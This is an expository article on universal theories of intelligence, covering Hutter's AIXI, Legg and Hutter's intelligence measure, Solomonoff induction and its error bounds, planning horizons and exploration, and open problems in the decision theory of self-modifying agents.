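# Universal theories of intelligence and the decision theory of self-improving agents: the work of Hutter, Legg and Schmidhuber

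## What would a theory of intelligence be that did not start from humans?

Universal theories of intelligence are attempts to define mathematically what it means for any agent, whether a person, an animal or a program, to act intelligently. The best known come from Marcus Hutter, Shane Legg and Jürgen Schmidhuber, computer scientists who worked at the same Swiss institute in the 2000s. Hutter defined AIXI, an idealised agent that tries to earn as much reward as possible in a world it does not know beforehand. Legg and Hutter used the same mathematics to define a measure of any agent's intelligence. Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement.

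This work addresses two questions. The first is what it would mean to act well in any world that a computer could simulate. The second is how an agent should decide when it can change the program that makes its decisions. The first question has had a detailed theory since the early 2000s, while the second has only partial answers.

Schmidhuber, known mostly for his research on neural networks, was scientific director of IDSIA, an AI institute near Lugano. Hutter, a physicist by training, joined his group in 2000 and published his first account of AIXI that year. Hutter recalls in *Marcus' Artificial Intelligence Page* that he hired Legg in 2003 for a doctorate on AIXI. The University of Lugano accepted Legg's thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), which Hutter supervised, and Schmidhuber was on the committee. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Hutter moved there in 2019.

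### The case against a human yardstick

Intelligence tests usually compare people with other people. An IQ score places a person within a group whose mean is set at 100. Legg and Hutter (2007) pointed out in *Universal Intelligence* that such a scale fails for machines, because some could outperform others by many orders of magnitude and every advance in technology would shift the whole population. Psychologists write separate tests for children and adults, but a separate test for each kind of thing would not help to compare a dog, a fly, a robot and a chat program. Human tests also include tasks such as remembering digits and doing sums, which measure nothing interesting in a computer.

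Researchers who study animals had already met a smaller version of the problem. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than by their other senses, so a test built around human eyesight would underrate them. Experimenters also can't explain the test to a rat, so they reward the right behaviour with food until the animal learns what to do. Legg and Hutter adopted this method for machines, which is why reward is so prominent in their theory. They acknowledged that a low score may mean either that the subject could not do the task or that it never found out what the task was.

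Legg and Hutter collected definitions that experts had given of human intelligence, looked for what these had in common, and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their theory therefore takes its concept of intelligence from humans, though not its unit of measurement. A sceptic could object that a supposedly neutral theory still rests on a human idea of success. That is probably true, but the problem is less serious than it seems. The concept of temperature also began with what feels hot or cold to humans, and physicists now apply it to stars.

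Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also wanted a formal definition because researchers who cannot agree on what intelligence is argue in circles and cannot tell whether they are making progress. He expected any model of human intelligence to be messy, but thought that ideal rational behaviour might have a short description. He compared it to the rule that repeatedly replaces a number z by z² + c, which fits on one line and generates endlessly detailed fractal pictures. The comparison shows that a simple rule can have complicated results, but it is no evidence that intelligence is an example. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued ten years earlier that it is not.

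### Yudkowsky's theory of 2002 and his change of mind

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and was a research fellow there. According to the EA Forum, the non-profit dates from 2000 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) described intelligence as a large system of specialised parts that depend on one another, like the organs of a body. He divided it into five levels: code, sensory modalities such as vision, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

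Yudkowsky criticized what he called physics envy, the search for one simple process behind all of intelligence. Physicists win prizes for discovering an unknown bottom layer, he argued, but the bottom layer of AI is already known to be ones and zeros. Knowing this does not help anyone build an AI, just as knowing that a bicycle consists of atoms does not help anyone build a bicycle. Yudkowsky did not propose to copy the brain, and he called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template". But he warned that engineers who tidied up the human design might throw out something important. He cited evidence from brain damage that the tissue used for face recognition, which looks like a human peculiarity that an early AI could do without, is also used to acquire other kinds of very fine visual expertise.

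Emil Gilliam, who read the draft, asked Yudkowsky whether he was keeping too close to the human case, since he had described the levels of human thinking and proposed no different ones for machines. Yudkowsky replied that engineers could not understand a completely alien design well enough to build it. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) called this reply an excuse and wrote that people who do not understand flight suppose that a flying machine needs feathers.

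Yudkowsky had treated human intelligence and natural selection as opposites until, by his own account, a science-fiction story changed his mind. He had invented a physical effect that restricted which outcomes could happen, although it neither thought nor evolved. This third case made him ask what all three had in common. His answer was an optimization process, one that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". This definition is sparer than Legg and Hutter's. Yudkowsky distrusted even the word "goal", because people who hear it imagine something that wants things, and then argue about whether a wise machine would come to want something better.

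He stopped using the human mind as his starting point. His argument against physics envy mostly survives the change, because describing what intelligence accomplishes does not settle how many parts a system needs to accomplish it. Under the same post, a commenter called Roko pointed out a weakness in the new idea. If a utility function can range over whole histories of the world, every agent trivially maximises some utility function, even an agent that only alternates between two outputs. A theory this broad is therefore useful only if it distinguishes better agents from worse ones.

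Breadth was still the right aim, if Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, had the proportions roughly right. He drew humans as a tiny dot in the space of possible minds. If the specification of a mind may run to a trillion bits, a claim about all minds has two to the power of a trillion chances to be false. (That figure counts specifications, many of which would describe the same mind or no mind at all, but the point does not depend on the exact number.)

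### Agents, environments and value

In the formal theory, an *agent* sends actions to an *environment*, which returns percepts. Each percept consists of an observation and a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's situation is. The *history* is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every possible history, the agent's next action or the probability of each action. The theory describes an agent only by its policy, so a neural network and a person pushing buttons count as the same agent if they follow the same policy.

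Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads. The player wins both coins for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the winnings are the reward. If the coins are fair, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is always to guess one, which earns an average of 50 cents a round.

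The *value* of a policy in an environment is the total reward that it can expect there. The difficulty is how to count rewards that come late. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and earns 1.0 in every round from then on. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 and the second 36. The second catches up only at round 640. *Discounting* settles such comparisons by multiplying a reward i rounds ahead by γ to the power i, where γ is a number between 0 and 1:

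$$V = \frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{i} r_i\right), \qquad \Gamma=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{i}$$

Here E is the expected value over all the ways the interaction could go, and dividing by Γ keeps the result between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, the agent looks about 20 rounds ahead, and the quick agent has a value of 0.9 while the explorer has about 0.21. With γ = 0.999, the explorer's value rises to about 0.94, which is higher than the quick agent's. Legg and Hutter did not want a definition of intelligence to depend on a number that anyone may choose, so they dropped the discount and allowed only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. The environments themselves then determine how early rewards are weighted against late ones.

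### Worlds the agent does not know

If the agent knows the true probabilities of its environment, the problem is solved in principle. Hutter credits the solution to sequential decision theory, which values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best continuation. An agent that does not know the probabilities can instead use a *Bayesian mixture*, a weighted average of hypotheses with weights updated by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in.

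Suppose the player in the coin game starts out thinking there is a 99% chance that the coins are fair and a 1% chance that both are trick coins with heads on each side. The probability of two heads is 1/4 with fair coins and 1 with trick coins, so every round that ends with two heads multiplies the odds of trick coins by four. After two such rounds, the probability of trick coins is about 14%, and guessing one head is still the better bet. After three, it is about 39%, and the player should switch to guessing two.

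This leaves the choice of hypotheses and of their starting weights. A universal theory includes every hypothesis that a computer could work with, so it needs a definition of a computer. The standard mathematical definition is the *Turing machine*, a device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can run the program of any other Turing machine. The theory is restricted to computable environments, but these can involve chance, because only the probabilities have to be computable. No program outputs the results of a truly random series of coin tosses, but a very short one calculates their probabilities.

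Hutter's theory gives simple environments more weight than complex ones. Intelligence tests rely on a similar preference for simplicity. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but people reject it because it is needlessly complicated. The theory measures how complicated an environment is by its *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas a typical random string has no description much shorter than itself. No program can calculate K in general, so real systems have to approximate it.

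The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, so the theory must fix one universal Turing machine as its *reference machine*. Any universal machine can run a translator program for any other, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to K(x), and this constant is the same for every x. Legg and Hutter expect it to be small for reasonable machines, but the theorem sets no limit on it, and for short strings a long translator can account for most of K(x).

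### When the decider can be changed

All of this work treats the agent's policy as fixed and measures how well it performs. The Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011), in a copy that a blog posted on 7 April of that year, credits Hutter, Schmidhuber and Legg with important work towards a mathematical theory of general intelligence, which nobody had yet connected with practical designs. The institute listed "reflective decision theory" under the same heading as a task still to be done. It judged that statistical decision theory "tells us little" about software that regularly rewrites its own source code in radical ways. It also wanted to know when a system's goals stay the same through such rewriting, and noted that giving the system a goal of preserving its goals is clearly not enough.

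The decision theory of self-improving agents, also called *recursive decision theory*, deals with agents whose options include changing the program that makes their decisions. Ordinary decision theory starts with a list of options, a probability for each outcome of each option and a utility for each outcome, and it recommends the option with the highest expected utility. This list leaves out the decider, yet the sequential version of the theory relies on the decider at every step, because calculating "the value of the best continuation" requires assuming that the same decider will be there to choose it.

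Suppose the coin game has twenty rounds left with fair coins, and someone offers the player three dollars to install a new rule that always guesses zero for the rest of the game. The player can expect ten dollars by carrying on as before. A player who assumes the best guess in every later round would value the offer at thirteen dollars and accept it. But the new rule wins only one round in four, so the player would end up with eight dollars on average.

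An obvious repair is to treat the installation as an ordinary move and write its effects into the environment. After the switch, the player's guesses have no effect, and the environment pays out as if each had been zero. The player then compares eight dollars with ten and rejects the offer. This is enough for a rule this simple, but the old policy remains in place and keeps sending guesses. The formalism therefore describes a player who has lost control of the game rather than one who has become a different player.

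The repair also depends on knowing what the new rule will do. If the new program is as complex as the old one, or more capable, the agent cannot test it in every situation in advance, and if it could predict the program's every move, it would have little need for the program. The agent has to rely on general reasons for thinking that the program reasons well. It arrives at those reasons through its own reasoning, which may be the same kind that the new program uses. In that case, the agent also has to judge whether its own reasoning is sound.

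Yudkowsky later discussed this difficulty in a talk at MIT, *Recursion in rational agents*, whose abstract appears in *Cambridge Meetup*. He wrote that standard decision theories begin to give "counterintuitive or incoherent results" for agents with detailed knowledge of themselves. He described a simple model in which the straightforward remedies produce agents that will trust weaker peers but not their own reasoning. MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* lists settings where traditional decision theory often breaks down, including costly computation, self-referential reasoning and the lack of a sharp boundary between agent and environment. All of these apply to an agent that can edit its own program.

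## How can one predictor learn every computable pattern?

To choose well, an agent has to predict what its actions will lead to, and in an unknown world it can base its predictions only on its past observations. Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, published a general method for this in 1964, and Hutter later built AIXI on it. The method, *Solomonoff induction*, takes a sequence of symbols and gives a probability for each possible next symbol. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues that any problem of inductive inference, such as classifying objects, can be rephrased as predicting the next symbol. From here on, the symbols are 0 and 1.

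### A computer fed with coin tosses

Solomonoff started without prejudice among programs rather than among sequences. M(x) is the probability that a program for the reference machine, written by tossing a coin for every bit, prints output that starts with the string x. Most such programs print nothing of interest, but some print long, regular sequences. A predictor that instead treated all sequences of a given length as equally likely would never learn anything. After a thousand 1s, it would still give a 1 and a 0 the same probability of coming next.

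A particular program p with a length of ℓ(p) bits turns up with probability 2 to the power of −ℓ(p), so M(x) is a sum over programs:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here U is the reference machine, and U(p) = x* means that U prints output that starts with x when it runs p. The sum includes only minimal programs, which no longer print x if any bits are removed from the end. Otherwise the sum would count the same program again for every string of unused bits that could follow it.

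Rathmanner and Hutter derive the greater weight of short programs by counting inputs. Of the 1,024 possible ten-bit inputs, 128 start with a given three-bit program, or one in eight, while only 16 start with a given six-bit program, or one in 64.

The probability that x continues with a 1 is M(x1) divided by M(x). Suppose the sequence so far is 0101 and only two programs print it. One has 10 bits and alternates forever, and the other has 13 bits and prints nothing but 1s after the first four symbols. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 8/9. (On a real universal machine, infinitely many programs print any given string.)

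### Why the probabilities fall short of one

Some programs print x and then stop, or keep running without printing anything more. They contribute to M(x) but not to M(x0) or M(x1), so M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x). Mathematicians call a function that allows this shortfall a *semimeasure*. Suppose M(x) is 1/4, programs with a total weight of 1/8 print 0 next, and programs with a total weight of 1/16 print 1 next. Then the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/4, and the remaining 1/4 is the probability that no symbol follows.

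Nobody can remove the silent programs beforehand, because no general procedure can determine whether a program will ever print again. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, instead divides the probabilities by their sum, which turns 1/2 and 1/4 into 2/3 and 1/3. A small drawback is that a computer's estimates of the corrected probabilities may rise and fall as it runs more programs for longer, whereas its estimates of M(x) approach the true value steadily from below.

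### The same predictor as a Bayesian mixture

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, also describes the predictor as a Bayesian mixture ξ, whose hypotheses ν may involve chance:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the hypothesis ν. Ideally the sum would cover exactly the computable probability distributions, but no program can list them all without also listing functions that aren't proper distributions. Leonid Levin solved this by including every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below, since a program can list all of those.

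The two definitions agree up to a constant factor, although programs are deterministic and many of the hypotheses are not. A fair coin shows how this is possible. Some short program, c bits long, copies the rest of its input to the output. To print a particular string of n symbols, it needs c + n specific bits of input, which occur with probability 2^−c times 2^−n. A fair coin gives that string probability 2^−n, so the sum over programs already contains the fair coin, with weight 2^−c.

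A mixture of only two hypotheses shows how the learning works. The predictor starts with a weight of 1/2 each on "always 1" and "fair coin", and the first five symbols are all 1s. This sequence has probability 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/32 under the second, so by Bayes' rule "always 1" now has a probability of 32/33. The probability that the next symbol is a 1 is 32/33 + 1/33 × 1/2, which is 65/66. A single 0 would rule out "always 1", and the predictor would assign a probability of 1/2 to each symbol from then on.

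Laplace's older rule starts by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. After five 1s, it gives the next 1 a probability of only 6/7. It also gives a probability of zero to the claim that every symbol will be a 1, and no amount of evidence can raise it. Hutter considers this a serious fault, since scientists have seen only a tiny fraction of all ravens and still firmly believe that all ravens are black. The universal mixture avoids this fault by giving every computable hypothesis some weight from the start.

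### How large the errors can be

The mixture adds up terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them. If μ is the true distribution, then for every string x:

$$\xi(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

This property is called *dominance*. In the coin example, the mixture gives any run of 1s a probability of at least 1/2, however long the run. In general, the probability the mixture gives the data can be lower than the probability μ gives it by a factor of at most 2 to the power of K(μ), and this limit does not grow as more data comes in.

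The error bound, which Solomonoff published in 1978, follows in a few steps. Dominance implies that the logarithm of μ(x)/ξ(x) is at most K(μ) ln 2. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, so this logarithm is a sum with one term for each symbol. On average over the sequences that μ produces, each term equals the relative entropy between the true and the predicted probabilities, a measure of how far apart they are. Let y be the true probability that the next symbol is a 1 and z the predicted one. The relative entropy is never less than 2(y − z)². The expected squared errors therefore add up to at most half the total:

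$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\left[(y_t - z_t)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

For the sum over programs, the right-hand side also includes a constant that depends on the reference machine. The two-hypothesis example replaces K(μ) with 1, because the true hypothesis has weight 2^−1. If the sequence is all 1s, the bound is about 0.35 and the squared errors add up to about 0.10.

If the shortest program for the true distribution has 20 bits, the total squared error is at most about 6.9 over an unlimited future. On average, then, at most about 690 of the predicted probabilities can be off by 0.1 or more. The bound doesn't limit when these errors occur.

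A finite total squared error also does not limit how many wrong guesses the predictor makes when it has to name the next symbol. Hutter closed this gap by comparing the predictor with one that uses μ itself, where both guess each symbol with the probability they assign to it. With K = 20, and ignoring the constant, if the predictor using μ makes a thousand mistakes, the other makes at most about 180 more. If it makes a million, the excess is at most about 5,300, or half a percent.

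These totals can be far too high once the predictor has seen some data. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of an endlessly repeated image that takes a million bits to describe. The total bound allows on the order of a million errors, but a second bound, on future errors only, drops to a small number after the image has appeared once. More strangely, the predictor gives a 0 a higher probability after a run of 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because a program that changes its output at a round number is shorter. Both probabilities are tiny, and Rathmanner and Hutter point out that a predictor unsure of the exact count would average out the difference.

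### Dependence on the reference machine

Someone could design a universal machine on which a one-bit program prints ten 1s followed by 0s forever, and every other program is one bit longer than usual. After ten 1s, a predictor that uses this machine is almost certain that a 0 comes next. If a 1 comes instead, the one-bit program is ruled out and the predictions match the usual machine's. K rises by at most one bit, so this machine adds at most about 0.35 to the error bound. A machine that needs a thousand-bit translator could add about 350.

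Hutter concedes that predictions can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical translator, but replies that nobody predicts from so little data in practice. If a scientist puts everything already known in front of the new data, the sequence becomes very long and the choice among "reasonable" machines matters little. This argument is convincing for a predictor with a rich history, but it still has to assume a reasonable machine, because for any fixed amount of data someone can construct a machine whose translator is longer than the data. A predictor can at least recover from a bad choice of machine. It is less clear that an agent can, because its actions affect what it observes.

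### Whether simplicity deserves the weight

Rathmanner and Hutter go too far in regarding the counting argument about random programs as a fundamental justification of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. The argument assumes that the bits of a program are the right thing to be neutral about, and anyone who doubts that simple worlds are more likely can doubt this too. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor for their measure of intelligence, but supports their idea of judging decisions across a wide range of environments.

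The universal prior has a better defence, which doesn't assume that the world is simple. The weights of infinitely many hypotheses cannot add up to more than 1, so any predictor has to give nearly all of them very little weight. Hutter shows that any other prior a short program can compute gives each hypothesis at most a constant factor more than its universal weight. Switching to such a prior can therefore improve the error bound only by a constant, and may make it far worse. The guarantee is still weak in a complicated world. If μ takes a million bits to describe, the error bound is about 350,000, which guarantees nothing for fewer predictions than that.

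The world does not have to be computable either. Even if no program can calculate a coin's bias, the universal mixture would still predict its flips about as well as Laplace's rule, because Laplace's rule is a short program and dominance applies to it.

Statisticians have a different notion of simplicity. A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and very different settings of them can give the same predictions. Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* describes Bayesian learning in such models and assigns each model a learning coefficient λ, which acts as a count of the parameters that matter. In a regular model, where different settings give different predictions, λ is half the number of parameters.

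Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connected λ with the sum over programs. They began with the *evidence* for a model, which is the probability it gives to the data, averaged over all settings of its parameters. This average is an integral over a continuous space, whereas M is a sum over separate programs. Troiani and Murfet therefore constructed a program that approximates the integral. It divides the parameter space into small cubes, uses its random input bits to pick one, and prints an observation drawn from the model at the centre of that cube. As it goes on, it picks smaller and smaller cubes inside the one it already has, so that the log-probability of observation number t is off by at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6. The program therefore gives any data a probability within a factor of about 5.2 of the evidence, no matter how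 much data there is. By dominance, and under Watanabe's conditions on the model, it follows for n independent observations that

$$-\ln M(X^n) \le nL_n(w_0) + \lambda \ln n - (m-1)\ln\ln n + O(1)$$

The first term is the code length of the data under the best parameters w₀, and m is a whole number associated with λ. The constant at the end includes the length of the model's description. The formula therefore contains both program length and the learning coefficient, but it gives only an upper limit. If a program can compute the best parameters exactly, then M also contains a program with those parameters written in, and its extra code length does not grow with n. In that case, λ matters only while there is too little data for writing the parameters in to shorten the total code.

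### Legg's limits on computable predictors

No program can compute M exactly. A program can approximate it from below, but nobody can tell how close the estimate is. Hutter argues that M can still serve as a "gold standard" for practical methods, such as file compressors, Schmidhuber's Speed Prior and, more recently, neural networks. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved that no short and elegant program can learn nearly as much as M does.

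Legg counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes on it, and he permits unlimited computing time and data. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence in which every symbol is the opposite of what it predicts. If the predictor starts with 0 and afterwards always expects the last symbol to repeat, the sequence is 101010…, and the predictor is wrong every time. The program for such a sequence consists of the predictor plus a few instructions, so a simple predictor always fails on some simple sequence. A predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must therefore have a complexity of roughly n bits or more itself. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this failure only because no program can compute its predictions and reverse them.

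Predictors of the required size exist. One of them runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and follows the first that agrees with the data. It has to contain the number of those programs that print forever, and there is no general way to compute this number. Legg then proved that, for any consistent formal system, there is a limit on n beyond which the system cannot prove that any given predictor learns every sequence of up to n bits. If such proofs existed for every n, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one and then print the predictor. The program would only have to contain the rules of the system and the number n, which takes about log n bits to write down. For large n, it would therefore be much shorter than n bits, which is impossible because the predictor it prints cannot have so short a description. Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000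 for reasonable systems and machines.

A result in his own paper limits how much this matters in practice. If, from some n onward, a single program can produce the first n symbols of a sequence in fewer than 2^n steps, then one fixed, simple predictor learns the sequence. The sequences that need complex predictors therefore take so long to compute that nobody is likely to come across one. But the simple predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. After only fifty symbols, that comes to about 2^102 steps for a single prediction.

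## How does AIXI choose what to do?

Unlike a Solomonoff predictor, which has no influence on the sequence it predicts, an agent influences what it observes. AIXI therefore has to predict what would follow from each possible action and then choose one. Its method of choosing comes from sequential decision theory and is easiest to understand in an environment that the agent already knows.

### Planning in a known environment

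Suppose the agent knows μ, the probability of every percept after every history and action, and will live for m cycles. In the last cycle, it averages the reward of each action over the possible percepts and takes the action with the highest average. In the cycle before, it does the same, but adds to each reward the value of the final cycle, which it has already worked out for every history that could lead there. Working backwards in this way, it finds the best action for every history:

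$$V^*(h)=\max_{a}\sum_{e}\mu(e\mid h,a)\,\bigl[r+V^*(h,a,e)\bigr]$$

Here h is the history so far, a is an action, e is a percept that contains the reward r, and V* is zero once the lifetime is over. Computer scientists call this alternation of maximum and average *expectimax*. A chess program looks ahead in a similar way, but it assumes the opponent will make the most damaging reply instead of averaging over the replies.

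*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) uses chess to explain why the agent must add up all future rewards. If the only reward is for winning, an agent that looks one move ahead sees no difference between most of its moves. It would still play very badly even if it were also rewarded for having more pieces on the board.

In Hutter's model, what happens next can depend on the agent's whole history, so the whole history counts as its situation. Designers of learning programs often assume instead that only the present situation matters, such as the current position in a board game. Because the history grows with every cycle, the agent is never in the same situation twice. It therefore can't learn by recalling what happened the last time it was in the same situation, and needs hypotheses that connect different histories.

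### The AIXI equation

AIXI gets these hypotheses from the universal mixture, which takes the place of μ. Each hypothesis is now a program q that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. It has to print each percept before it reads the next action, because an environment cannot react to an action that the agent hasn't taken yet. In cycle k, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

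The equation is easiest to read from the right. U is the reference machine and ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits. The last sum covers every program that prints exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ when it reads the actions a₁ to aₘ. Their combined weight measures how probable that complete lifetime of percepts is, given those actions. Because the first k − 1 cycles have already happened, only programs that reproduce their percepts count.

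The square brackets contain the total reward from the present cycle to the last one, m. Each Σ sums over the possible percepts of one cycle, each consisting of an observation and a reward. Each max selects the best action for one cycle, and the dots stand for the cycles in between. The "arg" at the front means the result is the best action itself, not the reward it leads to. Strictly, the weights should be divided by the probability of the history so far, but this would scale the value of every action by the same factor and leave the choice unchanged.

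AIXI learns by excluding programs once they disagree with the history, as Hutter explains, and the equation contains no separate learning rule. The programs output rewards as well as observations, so AIXI must learn both how its environment works and what earns reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) therefore describes AIXI's hypotheses as combinations of dynamics and reward functions.

### Exploration without a rule for exploring

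An agent often has to choose between an action whose reward it knows and one that might be better. Suppose that action L always yields a reward of 0.5. Action R always yields 1 in world A and 0 in world B, and the agent assigns world A a probability of 0.4. With one step left, the expected reward is 0.5 for L and 0.4 for R, so the agent chooses L.

With two steps left, starting with L gives 0.5 now and at best 0.5 on average afterwards, because L gives the same reward in both worlds and the agent learns nothing from it. If the agent starts with R, it learns which world it is in. In world A, it receives 1 and chooses R again, for a total of 2. In world B, it receives 0 and switches to L, for a total of 0.5. Starting with R therefore gives an average total of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, compared with 1.0 for L.

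The order of maximum and average is essential here. An agent that had to fix both actions in advance would do best by choosing L twice, for 1.0, while one that already knew the world before its first action would average 1.4. The agent here finds the best second action for each possible first percept and then averages over those percepts, so it values the information from R by exactly how much it improves the next decision.

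AIXI doesn't need occasional random actions to explore, as many practical learning programs do, because its planning already includes what it would do with the results. How much it explores depends on how long it can use those results. With m steps left in the example, R is the better first action whenever the probability of world A is above 1/(m + 1). If that probability is 1%, the agent tries R with 100 steps left, but not with 98.

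Hutter gives another case, in which an agent looks for the smallest value of an unknown function. The function has two possible inputs, 0 and 1, and its value at each is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The agent tries input 0 and gets 2. The average for input 1 is 2.5, so an agent that considers only the next result will stay with input 0 forever. An agent that minimises the sum of all its results will try input 1 if it has at least four tries left. With four left, the expected total is 7.75 for trying input 1 (2.5 for the first try and 1.75 for each later one) and 8 for staying with input 0. With three left, both plans have an expected total of 6.

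How well the agent explores depends on its beliefs. An agent that gives world A a probability of 1% and has 50 steps left chooses L every time. It receives no evidence about R, so if it is in world A, it never discovers its mistake.

### How far ahead to look

Hutter calls the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in AIXI. The reference machine is also an arbitrary choice, and the problem of beliefs that block exploration suggests that this choice matters more than he allowed. Setting the horizon to a fixed lifetime m is simple, but people rarely know in advance how long they will run a system, and often decide based on how well it performs.

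Geometric discounting, which weights rewards by powers of γ, removes the fixed end but introduces its own time scale. In the L and R example, an agent with no final step and γ = 0.95 tries R if the probability of world A is above 1/21, the same threshold as for an undiscounted agent with 20 steps left. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) defines the *effective horizon* as the number of steps that contain all but a small fraction ε of the remaining discount weight. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 5%, it is 59 steps, whatever the agent's age. Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) points out that for any such horizon, some task needs a longer one.

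Letting the lifetime grow without limit does not solve the problem. Hutter imagines an agent that can take l days of holiday, each worth a reward of 1, after √l days of unrewarded work. With a lifetime of 110 days, it does best to work for 10 days and rest for 100. If it alternated between two days of work and four of holiday, it would get only 72 days off. The longer the lifetime, the longer the agent should work before resting, so in the limit it never stops working and earns nothing. Hutter's heading for the example, "Immortal agents are lazy", does not fit this result, since the agent works every day.

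A horizon that moves with the agent can fail too. Suppose the agent receives a single reward of 1 − 1/k if it first presses a button in cycle k. An agent that always looks at the next ten cycles plans to press the button in the last of them. One cycle later it makes the same plan again, so it waits forever. Leike's discounting is *time consistent*, which means the reward in a given cycle keeps the same weight however close the agent gets to it. The agent then carries out its original plan, and with γ = 0.95 it presses the button in the fifth cycle.

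Some choices of weights also make the agent more far-sighted with age. If cycle k has a weight of 1/k², about half of the remaining weight at age t lies in the next t cycles. Hutter compared this with people, who seldom plan more years ahead than they have lived. He preferred a weight of 2 to the power of −K(k), where K is Kolmogorov complexity, because the effective horizon then grows faster than any computable function.

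Bounded horizons remain easier to work with. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), which presents a different universal agent, extends its results beyond geometric discounting only to discount weights that shrink even faster. Hutter was unsure whether the horizon is a minor detail if it is long and simple to describe, or a central problem for any system that plans.

### Prediction, games and teaching

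Hutter supports the claim that AIXI is universal by translating familiar problems into actions and percepts. In sequence prediction, the action is a guess at the next bit, and the reward is 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. The guess does not affect the sequence, so an agent that knows the probabilities guesses the more likely bit each time, and looking further ahead makes no difference.

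To predict a sequence, AIXI first has to learn that its rewards depend on matching it, which makes good guarantees much harder to prove. For a computable sequence of complexity K, Hutter proved only that a version of AIXI that looks one step ahead makes at most a constant times 2^K errors. When K is 20, 2^K is about a million. The bound for Solomonoff's predictor is proportional to K. Hutter's proof shows only that each error rules out at least one misleading program, and there may be 2^K of those. He suspected that AIXI's true number of errors is also proportional to K, since he could not construct a sequence on which it does worse, but he did not prove it.

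In a game, the opponent is part of the environment and the reward comes at the end. Against a perfect opponent, an agent that knows the rules and the opponent's strategy also plays perfectly. AIXI starts knowing neither. Hutter expects it to learn the legal moves first, if illegal ones lose the game at once, and then to recognise losing positions and delay defeat. It should eventually win by luck, or guess from the symmetry of the game that checkmating the opponent is good. After that, it should also exploit the habits of weaker opponents, which a strategy designed for perfect opponents does not do. This is plausible, but Hutter gives no bound on the number of games it would take.

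One win or loss per game is very little information, so a teacher may prefer to show the agent examples. In *supervised learning*, the environment presents questions with their answers, and sometimes a question alone, which the agent has to answer for a reward. Suppose the rule behind the answers takes 10,000 bits to describe. An agent that learns only from yes-or-no rewards needs at least about 10,000 questions, because each reward supplies at most one bit. With examples, the shortest programs that reproduce the agent's observations probably contain the rule already, because the rule helps to compress those observations. The agent then only has to learn from rewards to apply the rule when an answer is missing, which takes a short additional program. AIXI therefore doesn't need a built-in method for supervised learning, though Hutter's argument is again informal.

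These translations show that the framework is broad, but they are a much weaker guide to how hard the problems are, because the theory places no limit on computation. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a famously hard problem, but in the theory an agent that knows the distances solves it at once by comparing every route. Hutter admits that reducing such a problem to AIXI does not help solve it.

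### Why reward?

In Hutter's formalism, the agent and the environment are both programs that exchange symbols, and only the reward distinguishes their roles. Hutter included the reward because people will be part of the agent's environment and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". He also argued that nearly every known aspect of intelligence can be expressed as maximising some utility. For a robot, he suggested a reward that combines the state of its battery and body with marks from a teacher.

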